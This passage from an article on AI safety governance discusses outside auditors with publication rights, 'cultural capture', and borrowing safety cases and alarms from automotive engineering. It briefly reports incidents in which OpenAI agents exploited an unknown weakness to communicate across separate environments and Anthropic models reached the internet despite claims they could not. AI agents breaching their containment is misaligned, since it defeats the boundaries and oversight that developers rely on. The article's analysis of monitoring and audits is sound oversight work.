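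Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the accord by suggesting that AI companies host outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors would become part of the company they assess. Chiodo shares this worry but also says auditors need access to people more than to documents. They probably could not get that access without spending a lot of time inside the company.

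### Whether borrowing from driving helps

Safety cases are worth borrowing from driving mainly because they require developers to write down claims they would otherwise take for granted. In the Anthropic incidents, the failed claim was that the models had no internet access. At OpenAI, one failed claim was that agents in separate environments could not communicate. Both claims are easy to state, and each could have had a safety performance indicator, such as an alarm for any connection to an outside address or any message between environments. OpenAI's agents exploited a weakness nobody knew about, so testing for known weaknesses would not have found it, but an alarm might have shown within hours that the boundary had failed.

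Several other methods transfer with little change, and none requires a theory of how the model works. Developers can require a simple checker to approve irreversible actions before the agent takes them, release new versions in stages, and list which evidence a model update invalidates.

The opposing worry is that people would trust a safety case for an agent because they trust driving cases, which earned that trust through physics, crash records and decades of engineering practice. Feakins and colleagues call a document that merely confirms a decision already made "paper safety", and fear that frontier developers could produce it inadvertently. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply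 that a proper safety case is largely the collection of evidence about risks throughout development. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on companies doing that expensive work. Under the accord, a company could hire an auditor and hold a board meeting without writing an argument that outsiders can examine.

A narrow top claim is easier to support than a broad one. Engineers can support the claim that "the agent cannot change the live shop's data without the owner's approval" with access limits, a verified checker and tests of the boundary. They have no comparable support for the claim that "the agent poses no unreasonable risk in any job a customer might give it", since nobody can list the jobs or say what rate of harm people would accept. Customers may read a certificate for the first claim as if it covered the second. Desai warns about the same misunderstanding when major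 risks fall outside an audit's scope. Auditors could reduce it by printing the model version, tools, permitted addresses and excluded hazards on the certificate, and by making the certificate lapse when any of them changes.
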